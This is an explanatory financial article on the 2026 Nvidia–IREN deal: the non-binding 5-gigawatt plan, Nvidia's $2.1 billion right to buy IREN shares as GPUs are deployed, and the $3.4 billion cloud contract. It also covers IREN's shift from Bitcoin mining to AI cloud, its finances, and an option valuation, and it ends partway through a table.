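# The Nvidia–IREN partnership: the 5-gigawatt plan, the $2.1 billion share purchase right and the $3.4 billion cloud contract

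## What Nvidia and IREN announced on 7 May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Nvidia and IREN announced a partnership on data centers for artificial intelligence. Nvidia is the main supplier of graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors companies use to train and run AI models. IREN is a former Bitcoin miner that now rents out GPUs. The companies said they intended to support up to 5 gigawatts of AI computing at IREN's sites, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. IREN gave Nvidia a five-year right to buy 30 million of its shares at $70 each, for a total of $2.1 billion. Nvidia also signed a contract to rent about $3.4 billion of computing from IREN.

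Nvidia and IREN announced separate arrangements with different obligations, though some coverage made them sound like one large investment. The 5-gigawatt plan and the $2.1 billion share purchase right featured most prominently in the headlines, but they commit Nvidia to the least.

### The two companies

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs GPUs and sells them to nearly everyone who builds AI data centers, mostly inside servers that other manufacturers assemble. By 2026 it was also investing in its customers and suppliers. Quartz, citing Barron's, lists stakes or options in eight companies, including the data-center operators CoreWeave and Nebius. Earlier in the week of the IREN announcement, Nvidia had secured a right to invest up to $3.2 billion in the glassmaker Corning.

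IREN is an Australian company based in Sydney and listed on Nasdaq. It began as Iris Energy, a Bitcoin miner, running specialized computers that earn new bitcoins for the calculations they perform. In May 2026 it was still moving out of mining, which brought in $111.2 million from January to March, compared with $33.6 million from AI cloud services, according to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026). Mining therefore still made up more than three-quarters of its revenue. Nvidia had named IREN a "preferred partner" in August 2025, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miner IREN secures more multi-year cloud contracts, including NVIDIA GPU deployments* (2025).

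The trade press classes IREN as a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing, as in Edge Infrastructure Review's *IREN lands $3.4B NVIDIA AI cloud deal as neocloud battle intensifies*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, but alongside databases, storage and many other services. The basic unit of sale is the GPU-hour, one processor for one hour, and customers who need thousands of processors for years sign long contracts. Customers can rent the machines alone, known as "bare metal", and run everything themselves, or buy a managed service, in which the provider also supplies the software and staff.

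To sell a GPU-hour, a neocloud needs grid power, a building that can feed and cool the machines, and the GPUs, all in the same place at the same time. This is hard to coordinate because a grid connection can take years, while GPUs lose value whenever a new generation ships. A company whose chips arrive before its building is ready pays for machines that earn nothing. IREN had land and grid connections from its mining business, and Nvidia had the chips, so each had something the other needed. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-founder and co-chief executive, described the industry's bottleneck as "delivered data center and GPU capacity".

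### The 5 gigawatts: a statement of intent

In their joint press release, Nvidia and IREN wrote that they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of AI infrastructure across IREN's pipeline of sites "over time" (NVIDIA, 2026). They called the infrastructure "DSX-aligned". DSX is Nvidia's set of reference designs and software for planning, building and running large AI data centers.

The sentence leaves open almost everything a buyer or lender would want to know. "Intend to support" does not commit either company to build, buy or pay for anything, and support could mean engineering help, early access to chips, help with financing, or little beyond a common design. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a single 50-megawatt hall would be consistent with it. "Over time" sets no deadline. The sentence also leaves unclear who would own the GPUs.

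Lower down, the wording becomes slightly firmer. The companies "will collaborate" on making Nvidia's systems accessible to startups and larger businesses. They expect future work to focus on Sweetwater, IREN's 2-gigawatt campus in Texas, and the campus to become a flagship for the DSX design. The companies commit to no quantity, price or date, which is better evidence of how loose the commitment is than their legal warnings about forward-looking statements. IREN calls such statements "neither promises nor guarantees", but nearly every company with shares on an American exchange prints a similar warning.

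IREN's results release of the same day describes the plan more boldly, with "5GW Strategic Partnership" in the headline and neither "up to" nor "over time" in its summary of the collaboration. The 5-gigawatt figure is probably the size of IREN's whole portfolio, because the release gives the same total for what IREN calls its secured power, the grid capacity to which it says it has rights, whether or not anyone has built there. Nothing in either release suggests that Nvidia arrived at the figure by estimating how many GPUs it would ship.

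The 5-gigawatt statement is not an order for chips and specifies no buyer, seller, price, payment deadline or guarantee. IREN did place an order twelve days later, with the server maker Dell, and IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) on that purchase includes all of these terms. The buyer is an IREN subsidiary, the price is about $1.6 billion, and payment is due within 30 days of each batch's shipment. IREN, as the parent company, guarantees the debt unconditionally.

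### The purchase right: IREN's obligation, Nvidia's choice

The share agreement is binding, but mainly on IREN. Under what IREN calls a Securities Purchase Agreement, Nvidia may buy up to 30 million new IREN shares over five years at an exercise price of $70, "subject to certain conditions including regulatory". If Nvidia meets the conditions and chooses to buy, IREN must issue the shares at that price. If Nvidia never buys, it owes nothing and IREN receives none of the $2.1 billion. The press calls such a right an option or a warrant.

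In May 2026, Nvidia therefore gained the right to buy up to $2.1 billion of IREN shares but did not invest that amount. Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN* (2026) opens with the statement that Nvidia "will invest up to $2.1 billion", and a reader who misses "up to" could mistake this for a completed purchase. The headline of Capacity's *Nvidia takes $2.1bn stake option in IREN* (2026) is more accurate. Nvidia also had no reason to use the right at once, because IREN's shares closed on the day of the announcement at $56.85, below the $70 Nvidia would have paid.

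IREN's results release supports this reading. The company said it expected to pay for its near-term building from existing cash ($2.6 billion at the end of April), operating cash flow, loans against GPUs and "additional financing initiatives". It did not list money from Nvidia's purchase right among these sources.

Neither company's release gives Nvidia priority access to IREN's capacity, or IREN priority access to Nvidia's chips, though either might follow in practice from a close relationship. *Capacity* goes further than the announced terms when it writes that the option secures Nvidia "preferential access" to IREN's infrastructure.

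### The cloud contract: a signed sale

Under the cloud contract, Nvidia will pay IREN about $3.4 billion over five years, or roughly $0.7 billion a year, for managed GPU services to support Nvidia's internal AI and research work. IREN plans to run the service on air-cooled systems that use Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia GPUs, in existing buildings with about 60 megawatts of capacity at Childress, Texas. Roberts presented the deal as proof that IREN could sell "fully managed cloud solutions, not just bare metal".

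The cloud contract is the most concrete of the three arrangements because it specifies a price, a term, a place and a type of machine. But IREN will receive the full $3.4 billion only if both sides perform for all five years. When it announced the deal, IREN had not yet bought the GPUs, and it aimed to start the service from early 2027. IREN cautions in its filing that contracted sums bring in no revenue until the machines are in service. The risks it lists include customers terminating or defaulting and its own failure to meet agreed service levels.

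The joint press release does not mention the cloud contract, which IREN announced separately. Neither release makes the contract conditional on the share right or on progress toward 5 gigawatts. The contract covers 60 megawatts, or 1.2% of the 5 gigawatts, and under the announced terms this was the only part of the plan for which Nvidia had agreed to pay IREN for computing.

### The order of events

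The partnership, the cloud contract and IREN's quarterly results were all announced on Thursday 7 May. Revenue was $144.8 million, against the $220.2 million that analysts had expected according to MarketWatch figures in Quartz, and the net loss was $247.8 million, against an expected $52.9 million. More than half of the loss was a write-down, mainly on mining equipment that IREN was retiring. Reuters reported that the shares still rose around 9% in after-hours trading. The Nvidia news is the most likely reason, since revenue a third below forecasts does not usually lift a share price, although the effects of announcements made on the same evening cannot be cleanly separated.

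On 19 May IREN's subsidiary signed the purchase agreement with Dell for the Blackwell systems that the cloud contract requires. IREN announced the agreement on 26 May and repeated its aim of having the systems in service in early 2027. That was still the plan in August, when IREN told investors on its earnings call that it expected revenue from Nvidia to build up during 2027.

### Megawatts, IT load and run-rate revenue

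Data-center companies measure their size in electric power, because power limits how many GPUs a site can run. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Companies may report gross power, which is all the power a site draws, or IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers and runs the computing customers pay for. If a hall draws 60 megawatts from the grid and its fans, pumps and transformers use 12, its gross power is 60 megawatts and its IT load is 48.

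IREN has used both measures, gross power and IT power. In May it planned to reach 480 megawatts by the end of 2026 and 1,210 megawatts in 2027. In its results of 27 August, IREN (2026) gave targets of about 0.3 gigawatts for 2026 and 0.8 gigawatts for 2027, marked "(IT)". The later targets are more than a third lower, but some or all of the difference may come from the change of measure, and IREN gave no conversion between the two sets. The 5 gigawatts in the joint release has no "(IT)" label. If the figure comes from IREN's grid capacity, it is gross power, and the computers would receive less.

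Revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. IREN prefers to report annualized run-rate revenue (ARR), which is a year's revenue at a given pace. To calculate it, IREN multiplies the hourly price of each GPU running under contract by the 8,760 hours in a year, then adds storage and extras. A GPU that rents for $3 an hour and starts work on 1 September adds $26,280 to ARR from the first day, but only 30 days of rent, or $2,160, to the accounts for July to September.

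The same thing happened to IREN on a larger scale. On 26 August its operating ARR was $1 billion, or $250 million a quarter, while its most recent accounts, for April to June, showed AI cloud revenue of $70.5 million. That revenue then rose most of the way to the run rate, reaching $200 million for July to September, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. Operating ARR has therefore been a fair guide to IREN's revenue a few months ahead.

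Contracted and targeted ARR are weaker evidence because they include revenue from machines that are not yet running. They are also easy to confuse, since IREN counts the Nvidia contract in some totals but not others.

| Date in 2026 | ARR | What kind of figure | Includes Nvidia's $0.7 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $3.1 billion | Contracted | Yes |
| 7 May | $3.7 billion | Targeted for the end of 2026 | No |
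| 26 May | $4.4 billion | Targeted once the Nvidia service starts | Yes |
| 26 August | $1 billion | Operating | No |
| 27 August | $4 billion | Contracted for 2026 capacity | No |

On 7 May, IREN reported "$3.1bn ARR under contract, targeting $3.7bn". The $3.1 billion includes Nvidia, but the $3.7 billion does not. Without Nvidia, IREN had $2.4 billion under contract, which left $1.3 billion to find, rather than the $0.6 billion the two figures suggest. By late August it had signed enough contracts to close that gap, with $4 billion contracted for its 2026 capacity, of which a quarter was operating.

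Backlog is the total revenue still to come under signed contracts, however many years away. EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) put IREN's backlog at $20.3 billion in November. By these definitions, Nvidia's contract adds $3.4 billion to backlog and about $0.7 billion to contracted ARR, but it adds nothing to operating ARR until the GPUs at Childress are running.

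## IREN's change from Bitcoin mining to AI cloud

IREN had been renting out GPUs for a little over two years when Nvidia signed its cloud contract in May 2026. GPU rental brought in $16.4 million in the year to June 2025, about 3% of IREN's revenue, and $200 million from July to September 2026, or 88%. IREN was still enlarging its mining fleet in the middle of 2025, but over the next twelve months it wrote down the fleet's value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

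### From Iris Energy to IREN

Brothers Daniel and William Roberts founded the company in 2018, according to Fortune's company profile, *IREN*. It registered in New South Wales as Iris Energy on 6 November that year, a date given in its *Form 20-F*, the annual report it filed with the American securities regulator for the year to June 2024. It has mined Bitcoin since 2019, first at Canal Flats in British Columbia and later also at Mackenzie and Prince George in the same province. Its site at Childress, Texas, opened in April 2023. The plan at each site was to put computers next to cheap renewable power that few others wanted.

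The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 17 November 2021, close to the peak of that year's Bitcoin boom. According to Latham & Watkins (2021), the law firm that advised on the listing, the company offered 8,269,231 shares at $28 each, or about $231 million in total. The price valued the company at about $1.5 billion, according to The Block's *Energy-turned Bitcoin mining firm Iris upsizes IPO raise to $231 million*. The Block expected much of the money to go to Bitmain, which made the mining machines.

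In 2021 two Iris Energy subsidiaries also borrowed from NYDIG, a Bitcoin finance company, to buy roughly 35,000 mining machines. Bitcoin's price collapsed in 2022, and late that year the subsidiaries defaulted on $107.8 million, including interest and late fees, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Discloses $20M Settlement With NYDIG, Expands GPU Fleet* (2025). The loans were non-recourse, so the lender could claim the subsidiaries' assets but not the parent's. After litigation in Canada and Australia, IREN settled for $20 million in August 2025, when the accounting firm PwC was about to examine both brothers in Australia. Dell has better protection than NYDIG had on its 2026 sale to an IREN subsidiary, because the parent guarantees that debt.

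In August 2023 the company announced its first purchase of GPUs, 248 Nvidia H100s from the generation before Blackwell. It had no customer for them until February 2024, when Poolside, an AI developer, rented them for three months. The company then bought 568 more, and Poolside increased its rental to 504 and remained a customer until the end of August. All 816 GPUs were at Prince George, on the same site as mining machines. In 2024 Iris Energy said it aimed to sign contracts once GPUs were "installed and operational". In its 2026 deal with Nvidia, IREN instead signed the contract before buying the hardware.

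The company began trading as IREN on 15 February 2024. Its annual report dates its first GPU purchase to six months before that, but SiliconANGLE's *AI data center firm IREN's stock soars after it strikes $2.1B deal* (2026) dates the purchases to 2024, after the name change. Shareholders approved the legal change from Iris Energy Limited to IREN Limited on 20 November 2024, effective 28 November, according to a summary of the company's filing in Futu's *Iris Energy* (2024).

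### Why IREN gave up mining

Bitcoin's software limits how much miners can earn. It releases a fixed reward, 3.125 bitcoins since April 2024, to whichever miner completes the next block of transactions, and a block takes about ten minutes. All the world's miners together therefore earn about 164,250 new bitcoins a year, plus some transaction fees. A miner can expect a share equal to its share of the world's mining power. In June 2024 Iris Energy had about 10 of the network's 599 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle that completes a block). That was 1.7% of the total, enough to earn about 2,700 bitcoins a year.

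Adding machines raises one miner's share of the reward but not the total. If everyone adds machines, the software makes the puzzle harder about every two weeks, so blocks keep arriving at the same pace and each machine earns less. The reward for each block also halves about every four years, with the next cut due around April 2028. Iris Energy sold its bitcoins on the day it received them, so it had no stockpile to draw on and its revenue followed the price directly. Its mining machines also could not be used for anything else. In 2024, Iris Energy's auditor drew attention to "material uncertainty" over whether the company could stay in business, which the company attributed mainly to its dependence on Bitcoin.

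IREN first responded by mining more Bitcoin. In June 2025 it reached a target of 50 exahashes per second, five times its capacity a year earlier. Mining earned $65.5 million that month and AI cloud earned $2.2 million, according to IREN's *June 2025 Monthly Update* (2025). IREN still planned to run AI cloud as a second business alongside mining. On 28 August 2025, IREN (2025) forecast more than $1 billion a year from mining, if conditions held, and an annual pace of $200–250 million from AI cloud by December.

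IREN probably changed course because AI customers would pay much more for the same electricity than mining could earn from it. At the pace of June 2025, a record month for revenue, mining would have earned about $1 million a year for each of the 810 megawatts of capacity IREN then had. In August 2026 IREN reported that its recent three-year GPU contracts paid more than $20 million a year per megawatt. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second counts only IT load. GPUs also cost far more than mining machines. IREN expects to earn back the cost of the GPUs in about two years, after direct costs, which implies a price under $40 million per megawatt. Still, a twentyfold difference in revenue leaves a lot of room for such corrections. Microsoft signed a $9.7 billion contract with IREN in November 2025, and by May 2026 IREN was removing mining machines from working halls to make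 space for GPUs.

### How a mining hall becomes a GPU hall

A mining hall is a simple building. A substation and transformers step down high-voltage power from the grid, and switchboards feed it to rows of machines. Fans pull outside air through the machines and push the heat out the other side. The machines work independently and exchange so little data that an ordinary internet connection can serve a great many of them. If the power fails for an hour, the miner loses only an hour's income.

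Miners can profit from switching off their machines. At Childress, Iris Energy alternated between mining and what it called energy trading, using less power when Texas electricity was expensive.

To convert a site, IREN first removes the mining machines, which ends their income. It keeps the grid connection, the substation, most of the transformers, the building shell and the wide airflow path. Electricians rearrange the power supply to suit server racks, usually with two separate feeds so that one fault does not stop a rack. Servers also need better-filtered air and steadier temperatures than mining machines do. The company then installs the servers, the storage that feeds them data, and the network.

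The network is the addition that differs most from anything in a mining hall. To train a large model, thousands of GPUs work on pieces of the same calculation and exchange results many times a minute, so every server needs very fast links to the others. A single failure can halt the whole job, forcing the customer to restart from the last saved copy. GPU halls therefore normally have batteries for brief power interruptions and often generators for longer ones, though the amount of backup depends on what the provider has promised. IREN warns investors that interruptions could oblige it to pay damages or allow customers to end their contracts, so it can no longer treat power cuts or high power prices as good times to switch off.

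After installation, the operator tests the system, the customer accepts it, and billing begins. IREN expects revenue to grow over the months after each hall's delivery, so a converted hall earns nothing for some time from either Bitcoin mining or AI cloud.

Converting a mining hall saves the most time when the alternative is a site with no power. By mid-2024 IREN had paid $10.5 million in deposits for a new 1,400-megawatt connection in West Texas, with a target date of late 2026. A converted hall already has power, so it avoids that wait. The advantage is smaller over a new liquid-cooled building on a site that already has power, as at Childress, but conversion still avoids the need to put up a shell and install the pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that carry coolant to every rack. New construction is expensive. In the year to June 2026 IREN paid $3.0 billion for property and equipment other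 than computers, more than twice the $1.3 billion it paid for computers. Its accounts do not divide the $3.0 billion between new buildings and conversions, but the new halls at Childress and the substations must account for much of it.

The saving does not extend to the GPUs. IREN is installing air-cooled GPUs at Mackenzie, which had a capacity of about 80 megawatts as a mining site in 2024. A $2.4 billion financing covers 90% of their cost, so the GPUs alone cost about $2.7 billion.

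Air cooling also limits which GPUs a hall can hold. Nvidia's densest Blackwell systems put 72 GPUs in one rack, which gives off more heat than moving air can practically remove. In August 2025, IREN ordered 1,200 air-cooled B300 GPUs and 1,200 liquid-cooled GB300s for about $168 million, TheEnergyMag reported. The GB300s cost $96 million, or $80,000 each, which leaves about $60,000 for each B300. Part of the difference pays for the other processors and equipment in a GB300 system. IREN also had to build a 10-megawatt liquid-cooled installation at Prince George for the GB300s. Converted halls therefore suit customers who will accept less dense machines, as Nvidia has at Childress.

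### Revenue, losses and impairments

IREN's financial year ends in June. AI cloud overtook mining in the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

| Period | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud | AI share of revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | $484.6m | $16.4m | 3% | $86.9m profit |
| Year to June 2026 | $578.2m | $128.8m | 18% | $702.6m loss |
| January–March 2026 | $111.2m | $33.6m | 23% | $247.8m loss |
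| April–June 2026 | $66.7m | $70.5m | 51% | $684.0m loss |
| July–September 2026 | $28m | $200m | 88% | $263m loss |

Total revenue fell from $184.7 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $144.8 million in the next and $137.2 million in the one after that, because IREN was retiring miners faster than it could start billing for GPUs. A lower Bitcoin price also contributed. Revenue then jumped to $228 million, slightly above the $221 million analysts had expected. *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes the jump mainly to Horizon 1, the first of the halls at Childress that IREN is building for Microsoft.

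A large part of the losses is impairment. A company records a machine in its accounts at the price it paid, then reduces that value each year as the machine ages, which is called depreciation. If the company later concludes that it will recover less than the remaining value by using or selling the machine, it must write off the difference at once, as an impairment. Suppose a mining machine cost $3,000 and is recorded at $2,000 when its owner unplugs it. If it will sell for $500, the impairment is $1,500. The write-off uses no cash, since the owner already paid for the machine, but it is a real loss because the owner will recover $1,500 less than it expected.

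IREN recorded $638.8 million of impairments in fiscal 2026, mostly on mining hardware. It recorded $48 million of this from July to December 2025, $140.4 million from January to March 2026 and $450.4 million from April to June. IREN therefore probably dismantled most of its mining fleet in the first half of 2026.

IREN had an operating loss of $1,046.7 million on revenue of $707 million. Without the $638.8 million in impairments of old mining machines, the operating loss would still have been about $408 million. The net loss was smaller, at $702.6 million, because it included $558.5 million of unrealized gains on financial instruments, which are changes in market value unrelated to selling computing. Depreciation was $417.7 million. Selling, general and administrative expenses more than tripled to $449.1 million, as IREN nearly tripled its staff and paid more of its costs in shares.

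The AI business's reported gross margin of 86% for July to September calls for similar caution. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service. IREN's accounts for the previous quarter, when the margin was about the same, exclude depreciation from direct costs. The 86% figure therefore leaves out the wear and obsolescence of the GPUs, which is the largest cost of renting them out. It does show that power and day-to-day operations take up little of the revenue. Whether the business makes money depends on how long the GPUs can be rented out at good prices, and IREN's mining machines showed how quickly specialized hardware can lose its value.

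### The purchase of Mirantis

On 4 May 2026, three days before the Nvidia announcement, IREN agreed to buy the software company Mirantis for $625 million, according to SiliconANGLE. That is nearly five times IREN's AI cloud revenue for all of fiscal 2026. IREN had completed the purchase by 27 August. Its cash-flow statement to the end of June shows only $92.5 million paid for acquisitions of any kind, so IREN paid most of the price either later or in another form, such as shares.

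Mirantis brings IREN expertise that a Bitcoin miner would naturally lack. Managed-service customers expect the provider to divide a cluster among several teams and keep their data apart, assign jobs to free GPUs, detect failing machines and move their work elsewhere, install updates and answer support calls at night. Mirantis sells software for this work, built largely on Kubernetes and OpenStack, which are widely used open-source systems for running applications and private clouds. Its staff also support that software for other companies.

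IREN listed "supporting delivery of NVIDIA AI Cloud contract" among its reasons for the purchase. Daniel Roberts cited that contract in May as proof of IREN's managed service, but IREN did not yet own the company that was to help provide it. The service cannot be proven until it starts in 2027. IREN also expects managed services to bring in revenue on top of GPU rents, but gave no figure.

### Doubts about IREN's experience

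IREN was mining Bitcoin at full capacity in 2025, so investors have reason to ask whether it can run a cloud for Nvidia and Microsoft in 2027. The company itself warned in May 2026 of its "limited experience" in AI services, and by August it had softened the wording to a "shorter operating history".

Shareholders sued Iris Energy in New Jersey in December 2022, accusing it of misleading statements, including in the documents for its stock-market listing. The company replied that the claims were "without merit" and asked the court to dismiss them. A second suit covers shares bought between June 2023 and July 2024, when the company bought its first GPUs, according to a notice to shareholders from The Gross Law Firm (2024). These are allegations, and law firms publish such notices to find clients, so they are weak evidence about how well IREN runs data centers. In August 2026 IREN still listed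 "ongoing securities litigation" among its risks.

IREN counters that it can hire or buy cloud skills, while power, land and finished buildings are scarce and it has been assembling them since 2018. The tripled staff, five new senior executives and Mirantis all fit that argument. IREN also cites the Exemplar Cloud status of its GB300 systems, though Nvidia, which awards that status to cloud providers, is also IREN's customer and a possible shareholder. The best support for IREN is its $200 million of AI revenue from July to September, since customers would not keep paying at that rate for machines that did not work.

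That revenue is weaker evidence of whether IREN can build on time. In November 2026 the company said it might not reach its target of $4 billion in annualized revenue until February 2027, rather than by the end of 2026. It blamed a design change requested by a customer and suppliers' schedules, and said that contracts and funding for the target were in place, EconoTimes reported. Three brokers then lowered their price targets for IREN's shares, according to *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (EconoTimes, 2026). Cantor Fitzgerald cut its price target from $99 to $47, Macquarie from $90 to $55 and HC Wainwright from $74 to $56. All three price targets fell from above to below the $70 a share at which Nvidia may buy IREN stock.

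## Nvidia's right to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70

In early December 2026, IREN's shares traded at less than a quarter of the $70 Nvidia would pay for each under its purchase right. Nvidia would lose money by using the right at that price, so it will almost certainly wait. But the right lasts five years, and IREN's share price has swung widely enough before that it could still reach $70. The right also vests, or becomes usable, only in stages as IREN installs Nvidia's GPUs.

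### The legal terms

IREN wrote in a note to its May results that it had agreed to sell Nvidia "investment rights" under the Securities Purchase Agreement. The word "sell" suggests that Nvidia gave something for the rights themselves, but the note doesn't give a price for them.

The sale is a private placement, in which IREN offers the shares to one chosen investor instead of the public. Under American securities law, the buyer generally has to hold such shares for some months before selling them on the open market, unless the company registers them for resale. Nvidia may therefore be unable to buy shares at $70 and immediately resell them at a higher price. IREN does not say in its note whether it must register the shares, or whether Nvidia may transfer the right to another investor.

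The number of shares is "subject to certain adjustments". Such clauses normally preserve the terms of a deal after changes such as a share split. If IREN split each share into two, Nvidia would have the right to buy 60 million at $35, still for $2.1 billion. Some agreements also lower the exercise price if the company later sells new shares cheaply. The note does not specify whether Nvidia has this extra protection, which would be costly for IREN because it may have to raise money at far less than $70 a share.

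The note also doesn't specify whether Nvidia could use the right without paying cash. Many warrants allow this "cashless exercise", in which the holder takes its profit in shares. If Nvidia's right had vested in full and IREN's shares were at $100, Nvidia could pay $2.1 billion for 30 million shares worth $3 billion, a profit of $900 million. In a cashless exercise, it would pay nothing and receive 9 million shares, also worth $900 million. Nvidia's profit is the same either way, but IREN would raise no money from a cashless exercise. IREN's figure of $2.1 billion in gross proceeds therefore applies only if Nvidia pays cash.

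The note also mentions "regulatory limitations" without naming a regulator. The most likely limitation is antitrust review, because US merger law requires buyers to notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares, and $2.1 billion is far above the threshold. Such a review usually delays a purchase by weeks. If the five years began on the day of the announcement, Nvidia has until May 2031 to buy the shares.

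### Vesting and the 600,000 GPUs

The most important condition, which Daniel Roberts gave on a call with investors on 7 May, is that Nvidia's rights vest only as IREN deploys Nvidia GPUs across its campuses. According to IREN's transcript, they "only fully vest upon deployment of 600,000 GPUs". IREN was then planning to have 150,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, a quarter of that number. The highlights of that day's results release mentioned only "certain conditions", so investors who read no further would not have known that Nvidia could use little or none of the right at first.

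Roberts gave the end point in his prepared remarks but no schedule for reaching it. The simplest assumption is that vesting is linear, so that every GPU releases the same number of shares:

30,000,000 shares ÷ 600,000 GPUs = 50 shares per GPU

50 shares × $70 = $3,500 of possible investment per GPU

Air-cooled B300s cost IREN about $60,000 each in its August 2025 order. Even if Nvidia bought every share it could, it would invest about 6% of that amount in IREN per GPU.

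The table applies the linear assumption to IREN's May plans. IREN gave no GPU count for 2027, so the figure for that year assumes the same number of GPUs per megawatt as in 2026.

| Stage | GPUs | Shares vested | Cost to Nvidia at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 plan, 480 MW | 150,000 | 7.5 million | $525 million |
| 2027 plan, 1,210 MW | About 378,000 | 18.9 million | $1.3 billion |
| Full vesting | 600,000 | 30 million | $2.1 billion |

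Vesting could instead come in steps. If a quarter of the right vested with every 150,000 GPUs installed, IREN could install 149,000 without any shares vesting. A delay at one site could then hold back several million shares, while under a linear schedule it would hold back only the shares tied to the missing GPUs.

It also matters which GPUs count as deployed. The thousands that IREN was already running before the agreement may or may not count, and neither is it clear whether GPUs that a customer owns but keeps in IREN's halls would. Roberts said "deployed" in his main remarks, but later on the call he described Nvidia's ability to invest "as we commission GPUs". Commissioning means testing installed machines until they are ready for use, so it comes later than delivery. The count also depends on the unit, because a Blackwell GPU consists of two large chips joined in one package. A contract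 that counted chips would reach 600,000 with half as many packages.

IREN had probably reached only a small part of the total by late 2026. Quartr's *IREN Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports operating ARR of $1 billion in November, against a target of more than $4 billion from the 2026 fleet. If each GPU earned about the same rent, roughly 37,000 of the planned 150,000 were working. On the linear assumption, and if the older GPUs count, Nvidia could then have bought about 1.9 million shares for $130 million. IREN has warned of a delay to February 2027, but this matters little unless many more delays follow, because the right lasts until about 2031.

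### How much power 600,000 GPUs need

The partnership's size is given in gigawatts and the vesting condition in GPUs. The two can be compared using IREN's 2026 plan, which assigns 480 megawatts to 150,000 GPUs, or 3.2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 600,000 GPUs would need 1.92 gigawatts, or 38% of the partnership's 5 gigawatts.

The average combines two types of hall with very different power per GPU. IREN's air-cooled sites have 180 megawatts and, according to its release, about 74,000 GPUs. That leaves about 76,000 for the 300 megawatts of liquid-cooled halls that IREN is building for Microsoft. This works out to about 2.4 kilowatts per air-cooled GPU and about 3.9 per liquid-cooled one. Most of IREN's later capacity will be liquid-cooled. If the remaining 450,000 GPUs all went into halls like Microsoft's, the total would be nearer 2.3 gigawatts.

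Later GPUs will probably draw more power than Blackwell, and IREN is designing its Sweetwater campus for Rubin, the next generation. But full vesting would require all 5 gigawatts only if the remaining 450,000 GPUs used an average of 10 kilowatts each, about two and a half times the figure for Microsoft's halls. Nvidia could very likely earn the whole purchase right with less than half of the 5-gigawatt plan built. The right therefore gives Nvidia an incentive to support roughly the first 2 gigawatts, but no additional shares for the rest.

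Even those 2 gigawatts are well beyond what IREN has scheduled. Its May plan for 2027 would take it to about 63% of the threshold. The August targets, which count only IT load, give a similar result. If the 0.3 gigawatts planned for 2026 hold 150,000 GPUs, the 0.8 gigawatts planned by the end of 2027 would hold 400,000. IREN would then have more than three years to install the last 200,000, which is feasible on its own timetable but depends on sites that had no GPUs in 2026. Nvidia's own cloud contract would supply only 3–4% of the threshold, since its 60 megawatts would hold roughly 19,000 to 25,000 GPUs at IREN's ratios.

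### The share price since May

IREN's shares closed at $56.85 on 7 May, so $70 was 23% above the market price. After the announcement they rose by as much as 27% in after-hours trading, briefly reaching about $72. Most reports gave a smaller gain. The Next Web's *NVIDIA takes $2.1bn warrant in IREN* put it at roughly 9%, or about $62. Few shares change hands after hours, so a brief peak is weak evidence of what investors in general thought the deal was worth. A 9% rise added about $1.8 billion to IREN's market value, a little over half the cloud contract's total revenue.

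The gain lasted for at least three weeks. On 29 May the shares were at $62.28, about 10% above their 7 May close. Google Finance then gave their range over the previous year as $8.28 to $76.87, so they had already traded above Nvidia's $70 exercise price, which made that price look attainable.

By 5 November the price was $18.03, 68% below its level on the day of the announcement. AI shares were falling across the market, but IREN also had its own problems. *IREN Limited Plummets 67% in 6 Months* (Sirois, 2026) cited a missed milestone and a $6 billion funding shortfall. It also reported that two Wall Street firms expected returns of more than 400%. Forecasts so far above the market price are weak evidence of where the shares will go, but they show how widely opinions of IREN had diverged.

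The shares fell further before partly recovering. On 3 December the German article *IREN-Aktie* (2026) reported a strong rebound from a recent low of about €10.35. Four days later Sirois (2026), in *Hold IREN Between $11.50 and $17*, put the loss since the start of the year at 61%. From $15, within that range, the shares would have to rise 42% a year to reach $70 by May 2031.

### What the right is worth

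An option has intrinsic value, which is the profit from using it immediately, and time value, which comes from being able to wait. Nvidia's right would have an intrinsic value of $30 per share if IREN traded at $100, and zero at $70 or below. Nvidia can profit if the shares rise above $70 before the right expires, and it can leave the right unused if they don't, so the right was valuable in May even though its intrinsic value was zero.

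The usual way to estimate the total is the Black–Scholes formula, which values an option from the share price and how much that price tends to move:

Value = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

Here S is the share price, K the exercise price, T the time left in years, r the interest rate on safe investments and σ the volatility, a measure of how widely the share price moves in a year. N is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns d₁ and d₂ into numbers between 0 and 1. The first term is the present value of the share, counting only the cases where buying it turns out to be worthwhile. The second is the exercise price, discounted to the present and multiplied by the model's probability of those cases.

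For 7 May, S is $56.85, K is $70 and T is 5. IREN pays no dividends, so the formula needs no correction for them. The other two inputs are assumptions: an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 80%. These give d₁ = 0.89 and d₂ = −0.90, and the value of each right is then:

$56.85 × 0.813 − $57.31 × 0.184 = about $35.70

For 30 million shares, that comes to about $1.07 billion. In the model, the shares have only an 18% chance of ending above $70, but they sometimes end so far above it that the right to buy one share is still worth more than half the share's price.

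Volatility is the most debatable input. IREN's share price ranged from $8.28 to $76.87 within a year, with volatility above 80%, but few companies stay that volatile for five years. The table therefore uses three levels of volatility. The second column of values approximates the position in early December by assuming a share price of $15 and 4.4 years remaining.

| Assumed volatility | Value at $56.85, 7 May | Value at $15, early December |
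|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.85 billion | $0.07 billion |
| 80% | $1.07 billion | $0.14 billion |
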